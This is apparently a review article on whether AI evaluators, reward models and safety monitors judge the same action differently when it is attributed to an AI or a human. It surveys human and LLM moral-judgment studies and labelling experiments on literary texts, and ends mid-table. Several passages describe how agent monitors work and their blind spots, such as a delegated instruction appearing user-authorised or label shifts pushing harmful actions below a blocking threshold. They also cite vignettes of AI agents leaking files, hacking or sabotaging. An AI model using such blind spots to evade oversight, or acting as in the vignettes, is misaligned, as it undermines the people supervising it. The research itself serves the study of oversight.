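# Do AI Evaluators Judge Actions Differently When Told an AI Performed Them?

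## AI evaluators and how a change of author is tested

AI evaluators are AI systems that score or classify what a person or another AI system has written or done. Developers use them to grade answers, supply the reward signal in training, and check the actions of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by running commands, sending messages and editing files) before those actions take effect. Researchers have begun to test whether an evaluator's verdict changes when the prompt names a different author but the text or action stays the same.

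Suppose an evaluator reads two accounts of an assistant at a defence contractor forwarding a confidential file to an address outside the company, and rates the wrongness of each from 0 to 10. The accounts are identical except that the assistant is an employee in one, which scores 6, and an AI agent in the other, which scores 8. The gap could be a prejudice against machines, but the evaluator could also be inferring facts that the accounts leave out, since an employee might have had permission to share the file and an agent might not. If both accounts added that nobody had approved the transfer and that the assistant knew it, the evaluator would have little basis for that inference, and any remaining gap would look much more like bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a similar case, a simulated company where an AI assistant handles corporate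 email and can leak confidential documents to outsiders.

### Judges, reward models and monitors

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to grade, compare or criticise something. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the usual inputs as a question, one or more answers to it, and a rubric. The judge returns a number when scoring one answer, or a letter for the better answer (or a tie) when comparing two, often with its reasoning. The method is popular because it is fast and cheap. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, note that human assessors need coordination and training while a model labels documents almost instantly, and that Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to assess the relevance of Bing search results.

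A reward model is a model that developers train to score responses, so that the scores can in turn train another model. The standard kind, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out in detail, takes a prompt *x* and a response *y* and returns one number, *r*(*x*, *y*). It learns from pairs of responses in which one is marked as preferred. The probability that response 1 beats response 2 is

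P(1 beats 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)),

so scores of 2 and 1 give the first response a 73% chance. Only the difference counts, and a label that raised both scores equally would leave the preference where it was. The inputs have no separate slot for an author either. A label can act only if it appears somewhere in the words of the prompt or the response. *RRC* (2026) contrasts this design with generative reward models, which write out their verdict as text and take an extra instruction in ordinary language. That instruction is one more place where an author's name can get in.

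A monitor checks an AI agent's actions for harm or error, often to decide whether to block them or call a human. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one in the company's coding agent. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls (the commands the agent is about to run). The software removes the agent's own prose and whatever its tools returned, so that the monitor never sees a persuasive excuse. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about blocking, and runs a second pass with written reasoning only if the answer is yes. One case it should block is similar to the forwarded file case: an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it on an external service, though the user might have considered the contents confidential. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of monitoring for its internal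 traffic, with a model-based reviewer near the bottom and human responders at the top.

People cannot do all this checking themselves. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that an agent may act faster than anyone can review its work, or outside the reviewer's expertise. People also stop paying close attention. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of permission requests. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for people to check unaided. This definition combines two older ones, which *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents together. Amodei and colleagues wrote in 2016 of using limited human oversight effectively in training, and Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2022 of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger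 Models* (2026) describes the difficulty for training as getting a reliable reward signal under those conditions.

Many of these methods use an AI evaluator for part of the judging, so an error in its verdicts affects the trained model or the decision to let an action run. The more elaborate research protocols may still be some way from use, since *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory running them in production. Simpler monitors, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI describe, are already in use.

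### Actual, stated and implied source

These experiments involve three kinds of source, and most of the confusion in the literature comes from mixing them up. The actual source is whoever produced the act or text. The stated source is whoever the prompt names. The implied source is whoever the layout of the conversation suggests. All three can differ in a single prompt. For example, an AI agent from one company forwards a file, the prompt attributes the act to an employee, and the record of it appears where the evaluator's own earlier replies would normally be.

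The actual source of a text can affect a model's judgment even without a label. Dietz and colleagues describe a tendency they call LLM narcissism, in which a model gives higher scores to text from its own model family because that text resembles what it would have generated. This tendency is hard to isolate because different authors also produce work of different quality. One remedy is to keep the actual source fixed. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, used four documents he had written and changed only the filename, from "Document.md" to names such as "Document_from_Claude.md" and "Document_from_Sergey.md". Another remedy is to vary source and label independently. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, took items that a judge had selected and items that another model had selected, matched them for quality, and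 showed each under a true and a false label.

Chat models receive a conversation as a series of turns marked as the user's or the assistant's (the model's own), so the turn an action appears in implies its source. Khullar and colleagues kept an action fixed and moved it from a user turn to an assistant turn. This shifted the ratings a good deal, whereas stating outright that the model had written it had little effect. Testing only the explicit statement would therefore suggest that authorship hardly affects these models' ratings.

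The effect of naming a source can depend on how the name reaches the evaluator. In a small side test with one document, Popov had Claude Sonnet 5.5 score an exam answer with and without Claude's name in the filename. When he sent the filename through an API as part of the prompt, the name raised the mean score from 3.56 to 4.25. When another Claude model passed on the text, the two scores were practically equal (5.57 and 5.58). With an uploaded file, the name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. One document and one judge cannot establish a rule, but these results are reason to be cautious about applying a number from one set-up to another.

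### The label effect and the blind condition

The label effect is the change in verdict when only the stated source changes. For human and AI labels it is

label effect = mean score under "AI" − mean score under "human",

with identical content in both. If a set of stories about misconduct gets a mean wrongness score of 5.6 with AI agents as the culprits and 5.0 with employees, the label effect is +0.6. The sign needs care. On a scale of wrongness a positive figure means harsher treatment of the AI, and on a scale of quality it means kinder treatment.

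Popov traces his method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 experiment, which varied the names on CVs and found that recruiters responded to some names more than to others. A mean can hide effects that cancel out, which is an old weakness of this measure. For Gemini 4 Argon, one of Popov's three judges, the average scores of documents "from Chen" and "from Sergey" differed by only 0.05 points out of 10. But the name Chen lowered the score of a book extract by 0.35 points and raised that of the exam answer by 0.24.

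A label effect is the difference between two verdicts, so it doesn't show which label caused it. To find out, researchers add a blind condition, in which the evaluator gets the same item with no source. In the earlier example, the score was 5.6 with the AI label and 5.0 with the employee label. If the blind score is 5.0, the employee label changed nothing and the whole gap is a penalty on the AI. If the blind score is 5.6, the evaluator treats unlabelled culprits the same as AI ones, and the gap is leniency towards employees. A blind score of 5.3 would mean some of each.

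AI judges can show similar gaps between two author labels but differ in which label changed their scores. Chae and colleagues used the labels "your own selection" and "another language model" on a scale from 1 to 7. Both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored work about 0.3 points higher when it was labeled as their own, so they would look alike without a baseline. Compared with scores given without a label, GPT-5.5 scored work 0.34 points lower when it was attributed to "another language model" and did not change its scores for its "own" work. Claude Opus 4.7 scored its "own" work 0.28 points higher and did not change its scores for the other model's. Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels than under none, which a comparison of the two labels alone could not have shown.

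Conditions described as blind sometimes still indicate who wrote the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reproduces a widely used judging prompt that opens by telling the model that two "AI assistants" wrote them. A study that uses this prompt as the unlabelled baseline for an AI-labelled condition is comparing two AI labels. An answer's style can also reveal its author to the evaluator, even when the prompt doesn't.

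### Swapped labels, scores and choices

In a swapped-label design, researchers show the same items under correct labels and again with the labels exchanged. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, built theirs on thirty pairs of short passages, each pair with one by the French writer Raymond Queneau in translation and one by GPT-4, and asked which passage better matched a given style. One group of evaluators saw only "A" and "B", another saw the true authors, and a third saw the authors reversed. To take invented numbers, suppose that judges pick the AI passage 50% of the time blind, 35% with true labels and 60% with reversed ones. The passage has not changed, so the 25 points between 35 and 60 belong to the labels. (Haverals and Martin subtract the true-label figure from the reversed one, which makes their positive numbers a preference for the human label, the opposite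 of the sign convention above.)

A label can convey more than whether the author is human or an AI. "Human-written, by Queneau" also names a celebrated author, so Haverals and Martin repeated the test with "written by an award-winning AI" against "written by a human", and again with only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". Chae and colleagues left out model names for a similar reason, because a judge might respond to a brand's reputation.

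Their judges also chose between two items instead of scoring each one separately. In absolute scoring, the evaluator rates one item at a time, as when the forwarded file gets an 8 for the agent and a 6 for the employee. In a choice, it sees both items at once, usually with both labels, and returns only the winner. This avoids the problem that many judges use only a narrow band of the scale (all 10,944 scores in Popov's first study fell between 2.5 and 6.8 out of 10), but it loses information. A label worth 0.3 points flips the choice between passages that would otherwise score 6.0 and 6.2, but has no effect on the choice between passages at 6.0 and 8.0. A blind condition also can't separate a penalty from a bonus here. If the AI passage falls from 50% of choices without labels to 35% with both labels, the evaluator may have marked it down or marked the other passage up.

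### Effect sizes and AUROC

Studies use different scales, so they often convert their results to a common unit. Cohen's *d* divides the difference between two means by the standard deviation, the typical spread of the scores. A label effect of 0.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.2 gives *d* = 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The result depends on which standard deviation is used. If one judge's repeated scores for the same document have a standard deviation of 0.15 points and scores across documents have one of 1.5, a label effect of 0.15 gives a *d* of 1.0 with the first and 0.1 with the second. Popov's typical label effects of 0.1 to 0.2 points are likewise small relative to the scale (1–2% of it) but large relative to the variation in one judge's repeated scores. For GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% of individual scores lay within about 0.3 points of their average for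 the same document and label.

Cohen's *h* measures effect size for a difference between two proportions, such as how often a judge picks the AI passage in each of two conditions. The formula is *h* = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, where proportions have less room to change. A change from 40% to 60% gives *h* = 0.40, while a change from 75% to 95%, also 20 points, gives 0.60.

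For monitors, the more useful test is whether they still score harmful actions as riskier than harmless ones when the author label changes. AUROC measures this as the chance that a random harmful action is scored as riskier than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. If a monitor gives risk scores of 9 and 7 to two harmful actions and 6 and 2 to two harmless ones, each harmful action outranks each harmless one and the AUROC is 1. If a change of label lowers only the harmful actions' scores, to 7 and 5, one of the four harmful-harmless pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

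AUROC also misses changes that shift every score equally. If all four actions scored two points lower, their order would stay the same and the AUROC would still be 1. But a monitor that blocks everything at 7 or above would now let through the harmful action that used to score 7. A study of monitors needs both the ranking and the actual scores, because the most serious failures may be visible in only one of them.

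### When the source is evidence

None of these measures can show that an evaluator has made a mistake, because a label effect is only a difference between verdicts, and the source of an action can be a good reason for verdicts to differ. For example, the instructions for Anthropic's monitor treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Deleting a particular set of files is therefore authorised if the user asked for it, but not if the agent decided on it while carrying out a vague request to tidy up. A monitor that treated the two cases alike would be worse at its job.

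The same system shows how an agent's instruction can be mistaken for a user's. When an agent in Claude Code delegates part of its task to a second agent, its instruction appears where the user's message would normally be. The task then looks fully authorised to the second agent's monitor, although no person asked for it. Anthropic therefore runs a check when the first agent delegates the task, while the instruction is still recognisable as an agent's choice.

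## Moral judgments of the same harm caused by a human or a machine

Psychologists compared people's judgments of humans and machines for years before anyone tried the same comparison on language models. Participants read a short story, or vignette, in which either a person or a machine causes some harm, then rate how wrong the act was or how much blame the person or machine deserves. Language models learn from human writing, so the human results are the natural baseline for theirs. Those results do not show a uniform bias against machines.

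### How people judge crashes

Much of the evidence for harsher judgment of machines comes from driving. Liu and Du (2022) had 325 Chinese participants read a mock news report about a pedestrian killed by a semi-automated car, in which a driver and an automated system share control. Each participant read a version that attributed the crash to either the driver or the system, then rated blame from 1 to 10. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) re-ran the analysis on the original data in *Road Rage Against the Machine* and found that blame averaged 7.92 for the system and 7.42 for the driver, a small effect (*d* = 0.27). Participants also reported stronger negative feelings about the crash when it was attributed to the system, and Liu and Du argued that these feelings account for part of the extra blame.

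César Hidalgo and colleagues covered many more situations in their 2021 book *How Humans Judge Machines*, with 5,903 participants in the United States. In driving cases where the accident was bad luck, such as a tree falling or a dog running in front of the car, participants rated the driverless car's action as more harmful and less morally right than the human driver's, and held the car more responsible. The book's general rule is that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines* explains that harsh judgments of machines grow with the harm alone, while harsh judgments of people grow with the harm multiplied by the perceived intention. People see little intention in a human driver's accident, so even if the harm is serious, they judge the driver less harshly than a machine that caused the same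 harm.

That rule implies that the gap should shrink or reverse when the person seems to have intended the harm. It did reverse for biased decisions. Hidalgo (2021) reports that people rated human bias as slightly more harmful and less moral than machine bias.

Even the driving studies don't all agree. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues put a human and a machine in control of the same car and varied who made the error. When only one erred, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the human or the machine, but when both erred, they blamed the machine less. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham used vignettes about driving, medicine and military decisions, and found that participants blamed humans and machines by similar amounts for violating a norm.

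### Hacking, sabotage and a runaway train

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) used a version of the trolley problem. A runaway mine train is about to kill four miners, and whoever stands at the switch can divert it to a side rail, where it will kill one. In August 2025, 1,002 US adults each read one of four versions. Of those who read about a human repairman, 71.1% thought it permissible for him to divert the train, the same share as among those who read about a repair robot. With about 250 people in each group, this result is compatible with a real difference of up to 8 percentage points in either direction.

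The figure fell to 61.8% when participants also read that the company's engineers had programmed the robot, and 62.9% thought it permissible for the engineers to program it that way. Participants therefore judged "a robot" and "a robot that engineers programmed" differently, even though any reader knows that somebody programs robots. A study that compares "an employee" with "an AI agent" could get a different result if its AI version mentioned the developer. Chen and Xie asked about permissibility, however. They note that earlier experiments with similar dilemmas found a more one-sided pattern for blame, because participants sympathised less with the robot than with the human who had to choose.

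People can also judge humans much more harshly than machines. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told British and American participants about a user and an AI system that end up stealing money by hacking bank accounts. In one version, the user orders the hacking. In another, the user only tells the AI to make money, and the AI decides to hack. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants rated blame from 0 to 100.

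| Role in the story | Blame when an AI fills it | Blame when a human fills it |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the hacking | 57.3 | 86.8 |
| Hacks on that order | 47.5 | 87.1 |
| Only asks for money | 25.9 | 49.7 |
| Decides to hack | 73.8 | 93.9 |

The human receives 20 to 40 points more than the AI in every row. This comparison calls for some caution because Carro and Lagnado recruited separate samples for the original and swapped stories instead of assigning people to them at random, and the average age was 38 in one sample and 45 in the other. The roles also aren't quite equivalent, since a person can refuse an AI's order to rob a bank, whereas an AI that hacks on a user's order may look more like a tool. Carro and Lagnado think this difference in autonomy explains much of the pattern. As with the forwarded file, readers fill in facts about the culprit that the story leaves out.

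In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) described an office assistant that deliberately downloads malicious software onto company equipment so that the damage will excuse its late work, which gets colleagues into trouble. Participants (720 in the first experiment and 684 in the second) rated from 1 to 7 how likely the assistant was to do various bad things, such as breaking the law against orders. In the first experiment, the mean rating was 5.30 for a human assistant and 4.53 for a chatbot. In the second, which named the assistant Ezal, it was 5.58 for the human and 5.17 for the AI. The paper's text describes the chatbot in the first experiment as more harshly judged than the human, although its mean rating was lower.

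The double standard in the title is about how one agent's misconduct affects judgments of other AIs or other humans. In the second experiment, reading about the AI's sabotage raised the same rating for AIs in general from 2.51 to 3.61, while reading about the human's sabotage left the rating for humans in general almost unchanged (4.05 and 4.15). The first experiment used narrower groups, chatbot assistants and personal assistants, and one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of the others in its group by about the same amount for both.

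Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, also found leniency towards an individual machine. They compared a human, a corporation and a robot that each decide to use a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater, and the robot got the least blame. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) reports that much of the earlier work found lower blame for machines, but lists several studies that found no difference. In its own experiment, the result depended on the question asked. Participants thought people who had followed human advice were less responsible for their selfish choices than people who had followed an AI's, but they punished both equally.

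People therefore judge machines more harshly than humans mostly when the harm is accidental, particularly in car accidents, and often judge humans more harshly when the harm is deliberate.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges of car crashes

Chu and colleagues gave the driving vignettes to two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in the second half of 2023. They typed the survey into ChatGPT, treated each new chat as one participant, and asked the model to explain each score.

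Study 1 repeated Liu and Du's experiment in Chinese, with a target of 90 chats for each version of the crash. In the human version, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rated how far "the driver should be blamed for this accident", from 1 to 10. In the machine version, they rated the blame due to "the automated driving system and its manufacturer" on the same scale. GPT-4 blamed the machine more than the human (9.01 against 8.30) and rated it as more causally responsible for the death (9.73 against 9.32). GPT-3.5's ratings did not differ reliably on either question.

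Chu and colleagues preregistered Study 2, publishing the plan before they collected data. The study used four of Hidalgo's bad-luck accidents, in English. For each accident, each model gave ratings in 132 chats about a human driver and 132 about a driverless car, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. GPT-4 rated the car's action 0.08 more harmful and 0.08 less morally right than the human's, differences of a little under one step on the scale. GPT-3.5 rated the car's action 0.07 more harmful, but its ratings of moral rightness did not differ reliably between the two.

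Two other questions in Study 2 gave results in the opposite direction. GPT-4 rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human's, by 0.08, whereas Hidalgo's participants rated it as more intentional. GPT-3.5 also rated the car's action as less intentional in most of the accidents, but its overall difference of 0.02 could be due to chance. Hidalgo's participants also held the car more responsible than the human, whereas GPT-3.5 held it less responsible in all four accidents (by 0.07 on average), and GPT-4 did so in the two with a falling tree. In explaining their ratings, the models wrote that a car has no intentions or consciousness and that its developers and operators should share the responsibility.

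For Study 3, also preregistered, Chu and colleagues wrote a new vignette because the old ones might have been in the models' training data. In one version, another vehicle suddenly changes lane, and a driver working for a supermarket chain swerves to avoid it, loses control and kills a pedestrian on the pavement. In the other, a fully automated vehicle does the same. In November 2023, each model answered in 117 chats per version, in English, and 259 people in China took the survey. Both models and the human participants now blamed the automated vehicle more than the human driver.

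| Crash | Judge | Blame, machine | Blame, human driver | Gap | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | People (Liu and Du) | 7.92 | 7.42 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Study 1 | GPT-4 | 9.01 | 8.30 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Study 3 | People | 6.73 | 5.24 | 1.49 | 0.59 |
| Study 3 | GPT-4 | 6.72 | 3.80 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| Study 3 | GPT-3.5 | 6.38 | 5.35 | 1.03 | 1.31 |

The gaps in causal responsibility were smaller but in the same direction (*d* = 0.30 for people, 1.13 for GPT-4 and 0.59 for GPT-3.5). Participants in Study 3 did not report feeling worse about the machine's crash, so Liu and Du's explanation based on negative feelings doesn't hold for this group.

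### Problems with the comparison

GPT-4's *d* of 3.05 in Study 3 is very large by the standards of psychology and about five times the value for people, mostly because GPT-4's blame scores varied less. Their standard deviation was just under 1 point, compared with about 2.5 for people. In points on the scale, GPT-4's gap was about twice the human gap. Dividing GPT-4's gap by the human standard deviation gives a *d* of roughly 1.2. The same adjustment lowers GPT-4's *d* in Study 1 from 0.99 to about 0.4, not far from the 0.27 for people.

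GPT-4's scores varied so little because the 117 chats were repeated draws from one model, whereas 117 people would each bring a different history to the vignette. The chats measure very precisely how GPT-4 responded to this text at the time. The tiny *p*-values mean only that more draws would probably give the same answer, and they don't show whether the gap would appear with another crash or another model. The evidence on that question comes from only six crash scenarios and two models from one company.

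The wording is a more serious problem, because in Studies 1 and 3 the machine's blame includes its manufacturer's, while the human driver is judged alone. The driver in Study 3 works for a supermarket chain, but the question leaves the chain out. People do judge a machine and its maker separately. When Carro and Lagnado added a negligent developer to their hacking story, participants gave the developer a large causal role and lowered their ratings of the user, but not of the AI. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI, and 36% of them gave some to the AI system itself. After the jurors learned that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, they often moved part of its share to the victim or the user instead of the company that had deployed it.

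In Study 2, the responsibility question covered only the driverless car, and the models tended to rate it as less responsible than the human driver. Chu and colleagues suggest that the joint wording in Studies 1 and 3 is one reason for the discrepancy. If they are right, some of the extra blame in those studies was directed at the manufacturer. The wording can't explain everything, because the harm and moral rightness questions in Study 2 did not mention a manufacturer and GPT-4 still rated the driverless car's action as worse. But those differences were under a tenth of the scale, and they are a better estimate of how GPT-4 judges the machine itself than the 2.92 points from Study 3.

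The machine version of Study 3 also included a description of fully automated vehicles, which the human version did not need. It is unclear how this affected the scores, but a reader who has just learned what such a vehicle can do may expect it to handle a sudden lane change.

GPT-4's large gap can also be read as unusual leniency toward an unlucky human driver. GPT-4 and the human participants scored the machine almost identically (6.72 and 6.73), but GPT-4 gave the human driver only 3.80, while participants gave 5.24. Chu and colleagues had no blind condition to show whether the label "driver" lowered the score or the label "fully automated vehicle" raised it. A blind condition would be awkward to write for a car crash, since most readers will assume a human driver unless the story mentions another kind. It would be easier for an office task such as sending an email, which either an employee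 or an AI agent might plausibly do.

### Newer models and harms other than crashes

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations out of date and already behaved differently from each other in Study 1, so it would be useful to test current models on the same vignettes. No one seems to have published that test, or any direct comparison of how LLMs judge a human and a machine for lying, leaking data, making a medical decision or failing to report wrongdoing. Such a test may exist under another description, but for now Chu and colleagues' study is essentially the only evidence on how LLMs morally judge the same harm by a human and by a machine.

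Two recent studies examined how models assign responsibility, but neither changed the culprit from human to AI while keeping the act fixed. In *Actual or counterfactual?*, Bigelow, Xiang and colleagues had ten models from three companies assign responsibility to partners in a joint task. The models relied mainly on how much force each partner had applied, whereas people consider effort, and this difference appeared when the partners failed. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) put models in the position of a partner. People claimed more credit for joint successes than blame for joint failures, by 0.081 on average, while the gap for LLM agents was only 0.031.

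Judgments of self-driving cars are also a poor guide to judgments of other AI systems. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, asked 975 Americans about 26 entities, including 14 AI systems. One measure combined how wrong it would be for the entity to harm someone with how much it would deserve to be held responsible for a bad outcome. A Tesla with Full Self-Driving scored highest of the AI systems, about the same as a chimpanzee. An AI evaluator that had picked up human attitudes might therefore hold a self-driving car more responsible for harm than a chatbot or an email assistant.

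The direction of the effect is uncertain too. If current models follow people's judgments of deliberate misconduct, they should give a lower wrongness score to an AI agent that forwards a confidential file than to an employee who does the same. Extrapolating from the crash studies predicts the opposite. In Study 2, GPT-4 matched people on harm but contradicted them on intention and responsibility, so the human results may not settle the question. An experiment with a few dozen office vignettes and several current models would be cheap, and more informative than further extrapolation from the crash studies.

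### Changing the user or the narrator

Researchers have better evidence that LLMs' moral ratings change with other identities in the prompt. Fourie, Ray and Manicom (2026), in *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models*, varied the user's profession across 12,000 conversations. In each one, the user first sent four messages about neutral work matters that revealed one of twenty professions, from judge to payday lender. The user then asked the model to rate how wrong one of ten acts was, from 0 to 100. The acts were general, such as killing, cheating or breaking the law, with no culprit or story, and the user never expressed a moral view.

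Both GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed their ratings with the user's profession. GPT-4.1-mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by 36.2 points across professions. The widest gap was 36.8 points, for depriving someone of pleasure. With some users, such as a judge or a debt collector, the model rated breaking the law as more wrong than killing. The changes often had some connection to the job. For example, GPT-4.1-mini rated cheating most wrong when the user was a casino pit boss.

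GPT-4's gap of 2.92 points in the supermarket crash, about a third of its scale, can't be compared directly with the effect Fourie and colleagues found, though the two may look equally large. Their figure is the distance between the highest and lowest averages among twenty professions. If those averages follow a normal distribution, that distance will be about three times the typical difference between two professions picked at random. Their results do show that a label has little effect when ratings are already near the top of the scale. Gemini rated killing at 99.5 on average, and the user's job hardly changed this. GPT-4's causal responsibility scores in Study 1, both above 9 out of 10, may also have been too close to the maximum to differ much. Vignettes about moderate or debatable wrongs are more likely to reveal a label effect than vignettes about atrocities.

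Fourie and colleagues also had trouble finding a blind condition. In their pilot tests, even a generic opening conversation led the models to attribute a profession to the user, so the researchers compared each profession with the average of all twenty instead of using a neutral baseline.

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) found that many models judge male and female culprits differently, and that these differences vary considerably between models. This variation is a reason not to assume that other models treat driverless cars as GPT-4 does.

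In *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, Farzi, Dietz and Carton took arguments between Wikipedia editors that ended in exactly one personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me". Four models (GPT-4.1-mini and three small open-weight ones) then answered questions about the exchange. With ordinary usernames, the models picked the attacker as the person whose behaviour was more problematic 66.7% of the time. When the attacker was "Me", this fell to 58.5%. When the attack was removed from the transcript, naming the attacker "Me" lowered the rate from 48.2% to 38.3%.

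Farzi and colleagues also report that up to 40.6% of the judgments that had agreed with the attacker label under ordinary usernames became wrong when the attacker was renamed "Me". That number overstates the bias because answers also flip at random between runs, so the drops of 8 to 10 points are the safer measure. When the models had to predict from the build-up alone whether an attack would follow, 17.1% of their correct answers also flipped, although the average barely changed.

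Labelling the attacker "Me" made the models less inclined to blame that person, but had much less effect on whether they recognised the attack. When asked whether the conversation contained a personal attack, with the attack in full view, they said yes 75.8% of the time with usernames and 75.0% with the "Me" label.

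## Literary writing labelled as human or AI work

Creative writing provides firmer evidence on AI evaluators than the crash vignettes do, because researchers have tested more models and changed only the label between versions. In the most detailed of these experiments, Haverals and Martin gave the same pairs of texts to people and to language models. Both groups favoured whichever text had the human label, and the models favoured it more.

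### Thirty retellings of a quarrel on a bus

Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947) tells one trivial story ninety-nine times. A young man with a long neck and an odd hat quarrels with another passenger on a crowded bus. Two hours later the narrator sees him outside a station with a friend, who thinks his overcoat needs another button. The versions include a dream, a sonnet, a haiku and a string of exclamations.

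Haverals and Martin's thirty human texts come from Barbara Wright's English translation. GPT-4 wrote the AI versions from only the plainest telling in the book, called "Notation", and a short instruction, such as "rewrite the story in a Cockney dialect". The researchers removed stray introductory phrases from its output but changed nothing else. Both texts in a pair therefore tell the same story, so the evaluator has to choose on style.

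Evaluators read a short description of the target style, then picked the passage that matched it better. The passages had no labels, correct labels or reversed labels. The correct labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4".

The 556 people in Study 1, recruited online, each judged five pairs in only one condition. Those in the blind group saw no mention of AI. Thirteen models from eight companies judged all thirty pairs three times in each condition. GPT-4 was not among them, so no model judged its own writing.

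### People and models with the same labels

The table gives the share of choices that went to GPT-4's text.

| Evaluators | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Swing between the two labelled conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

When models were the judges, GPT-4's text lost 19.6 points when correctly labelled and gained 14.7 when labelled as Queneau's. When people were the judges, it lost 7.5 points and gained 6.2 under the same labels. These figures combine any penalty for AI authorship with any bonus for human authorship. People also decided faster with labels, averaging about 90 seconds compared with 116 without them, which would make sense if they used the label as a shortcut.

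All thirteen models had a larger swing than the human average. Cohen's *h* was 0.28 for people and ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without GPT-3.5 Turbo, the models' mean was still 0.67.

The models' 49.4% in the blind condition is an average of strong preferences in opposite directions, not a sign of indifference. Without labels, they never chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation" and chose its "Logical analysis" 95% of the time. Labels had much less effect on such lopsided pairs. The average swing was 16 points in the twelve styles where the models' blind choices split more unevenly than 80 to 20, compared with 48 points in the twelve where they split more evenly than 70 to 30.

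The Cockney pair had one of the largest swings. Models chose GPT-4's version 59% of the time without labels, 23% with correct labels and 90% with reversed labels. Wright had respelled almost every word to imitate the accent, while GPT-4 mostly added slang such as "geezer". Either approach is defensible, which may be why the labels affected so many choices. Human judges had a swing of 12 points on this pair.

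Queneau's name accounts for part of the effect. Haverals and Martin repeated the test on models with three changes of set-up:

| Version of the test | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
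| The same neutral labels, with random sampling turned off | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

These effects are about a third smaller than the original, or slightly more than a third with the award-winning AI, though Haverals and Martin describe them as comparable in size. The neutral labels give a better estimate of the effect of the words "human" and "AI" alone, which is still large at 23 points. The claim that models are 2.5 times as biased as people comes from the original labels and may not hold for the neutral ones, which no human participants saw. People might also have reacted less without a famous author's name.

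### Fourteen models as writers and judges

Study 1 used only GPT-4's writing, so the results might have depended on some quirk of its style. In Study 2, GPT-4 joined the other thirteen models, and all fourteen wrote their own versions of the thirty exercises. Each model then judged all 420 texts against Queneau's, once in each condition, producing 17,596 valid judgments. The correct labels named the particular model that wrote the text.

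The judges chose the AI text 54.5% of the time blind, 39.9% with correct labels and 65.7% with reversed labels, a swing of 25.8 points between the two labelled conditions. Removing any one model, as writer or as judge, left the swing between 23.6 and 27.1 points. The swing varied more by judge than by writer. Cohere's Command R averaged 54.8 points as a judge, while Llama 3.3 70B, the writer whose texts were most affected, averaged 30.5.

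The swing ranged from −6.7 to +70.0 points across the 196 combinations of judge and writer. Each combination had only thirty choices per condition, so one choice changes the result by 3.3 points, and −6.7 is a difference of two choices. The negative values are therefore poor evidence that any model prefers AI labels.

Haverals and Martin showed each judge the same two texts under correct and reversed labels, and its choice changed in 32.5% of cases. Given a net swing of 25.8 points, the choice must have moved towards the human label in roughly 29% of cases and away from it in roughly 3%.

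### The text without the letter "e"

Most of the thirty styles have no right answer, but anyone can check the lipogram, a text that leaves out a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's version never breaks the rule, and calls the Saint-Lazare station "Saint-Thingy" to avoid the letter. GPT-4's version breaks the rule nine times, four times in French place names and five in ordinary words such as "crowded" and "side".

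| Evaluators | GPT-4's lipogram chosen, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.7% | 38.7% (12 of 31) | 18.2% (6 of 33) |
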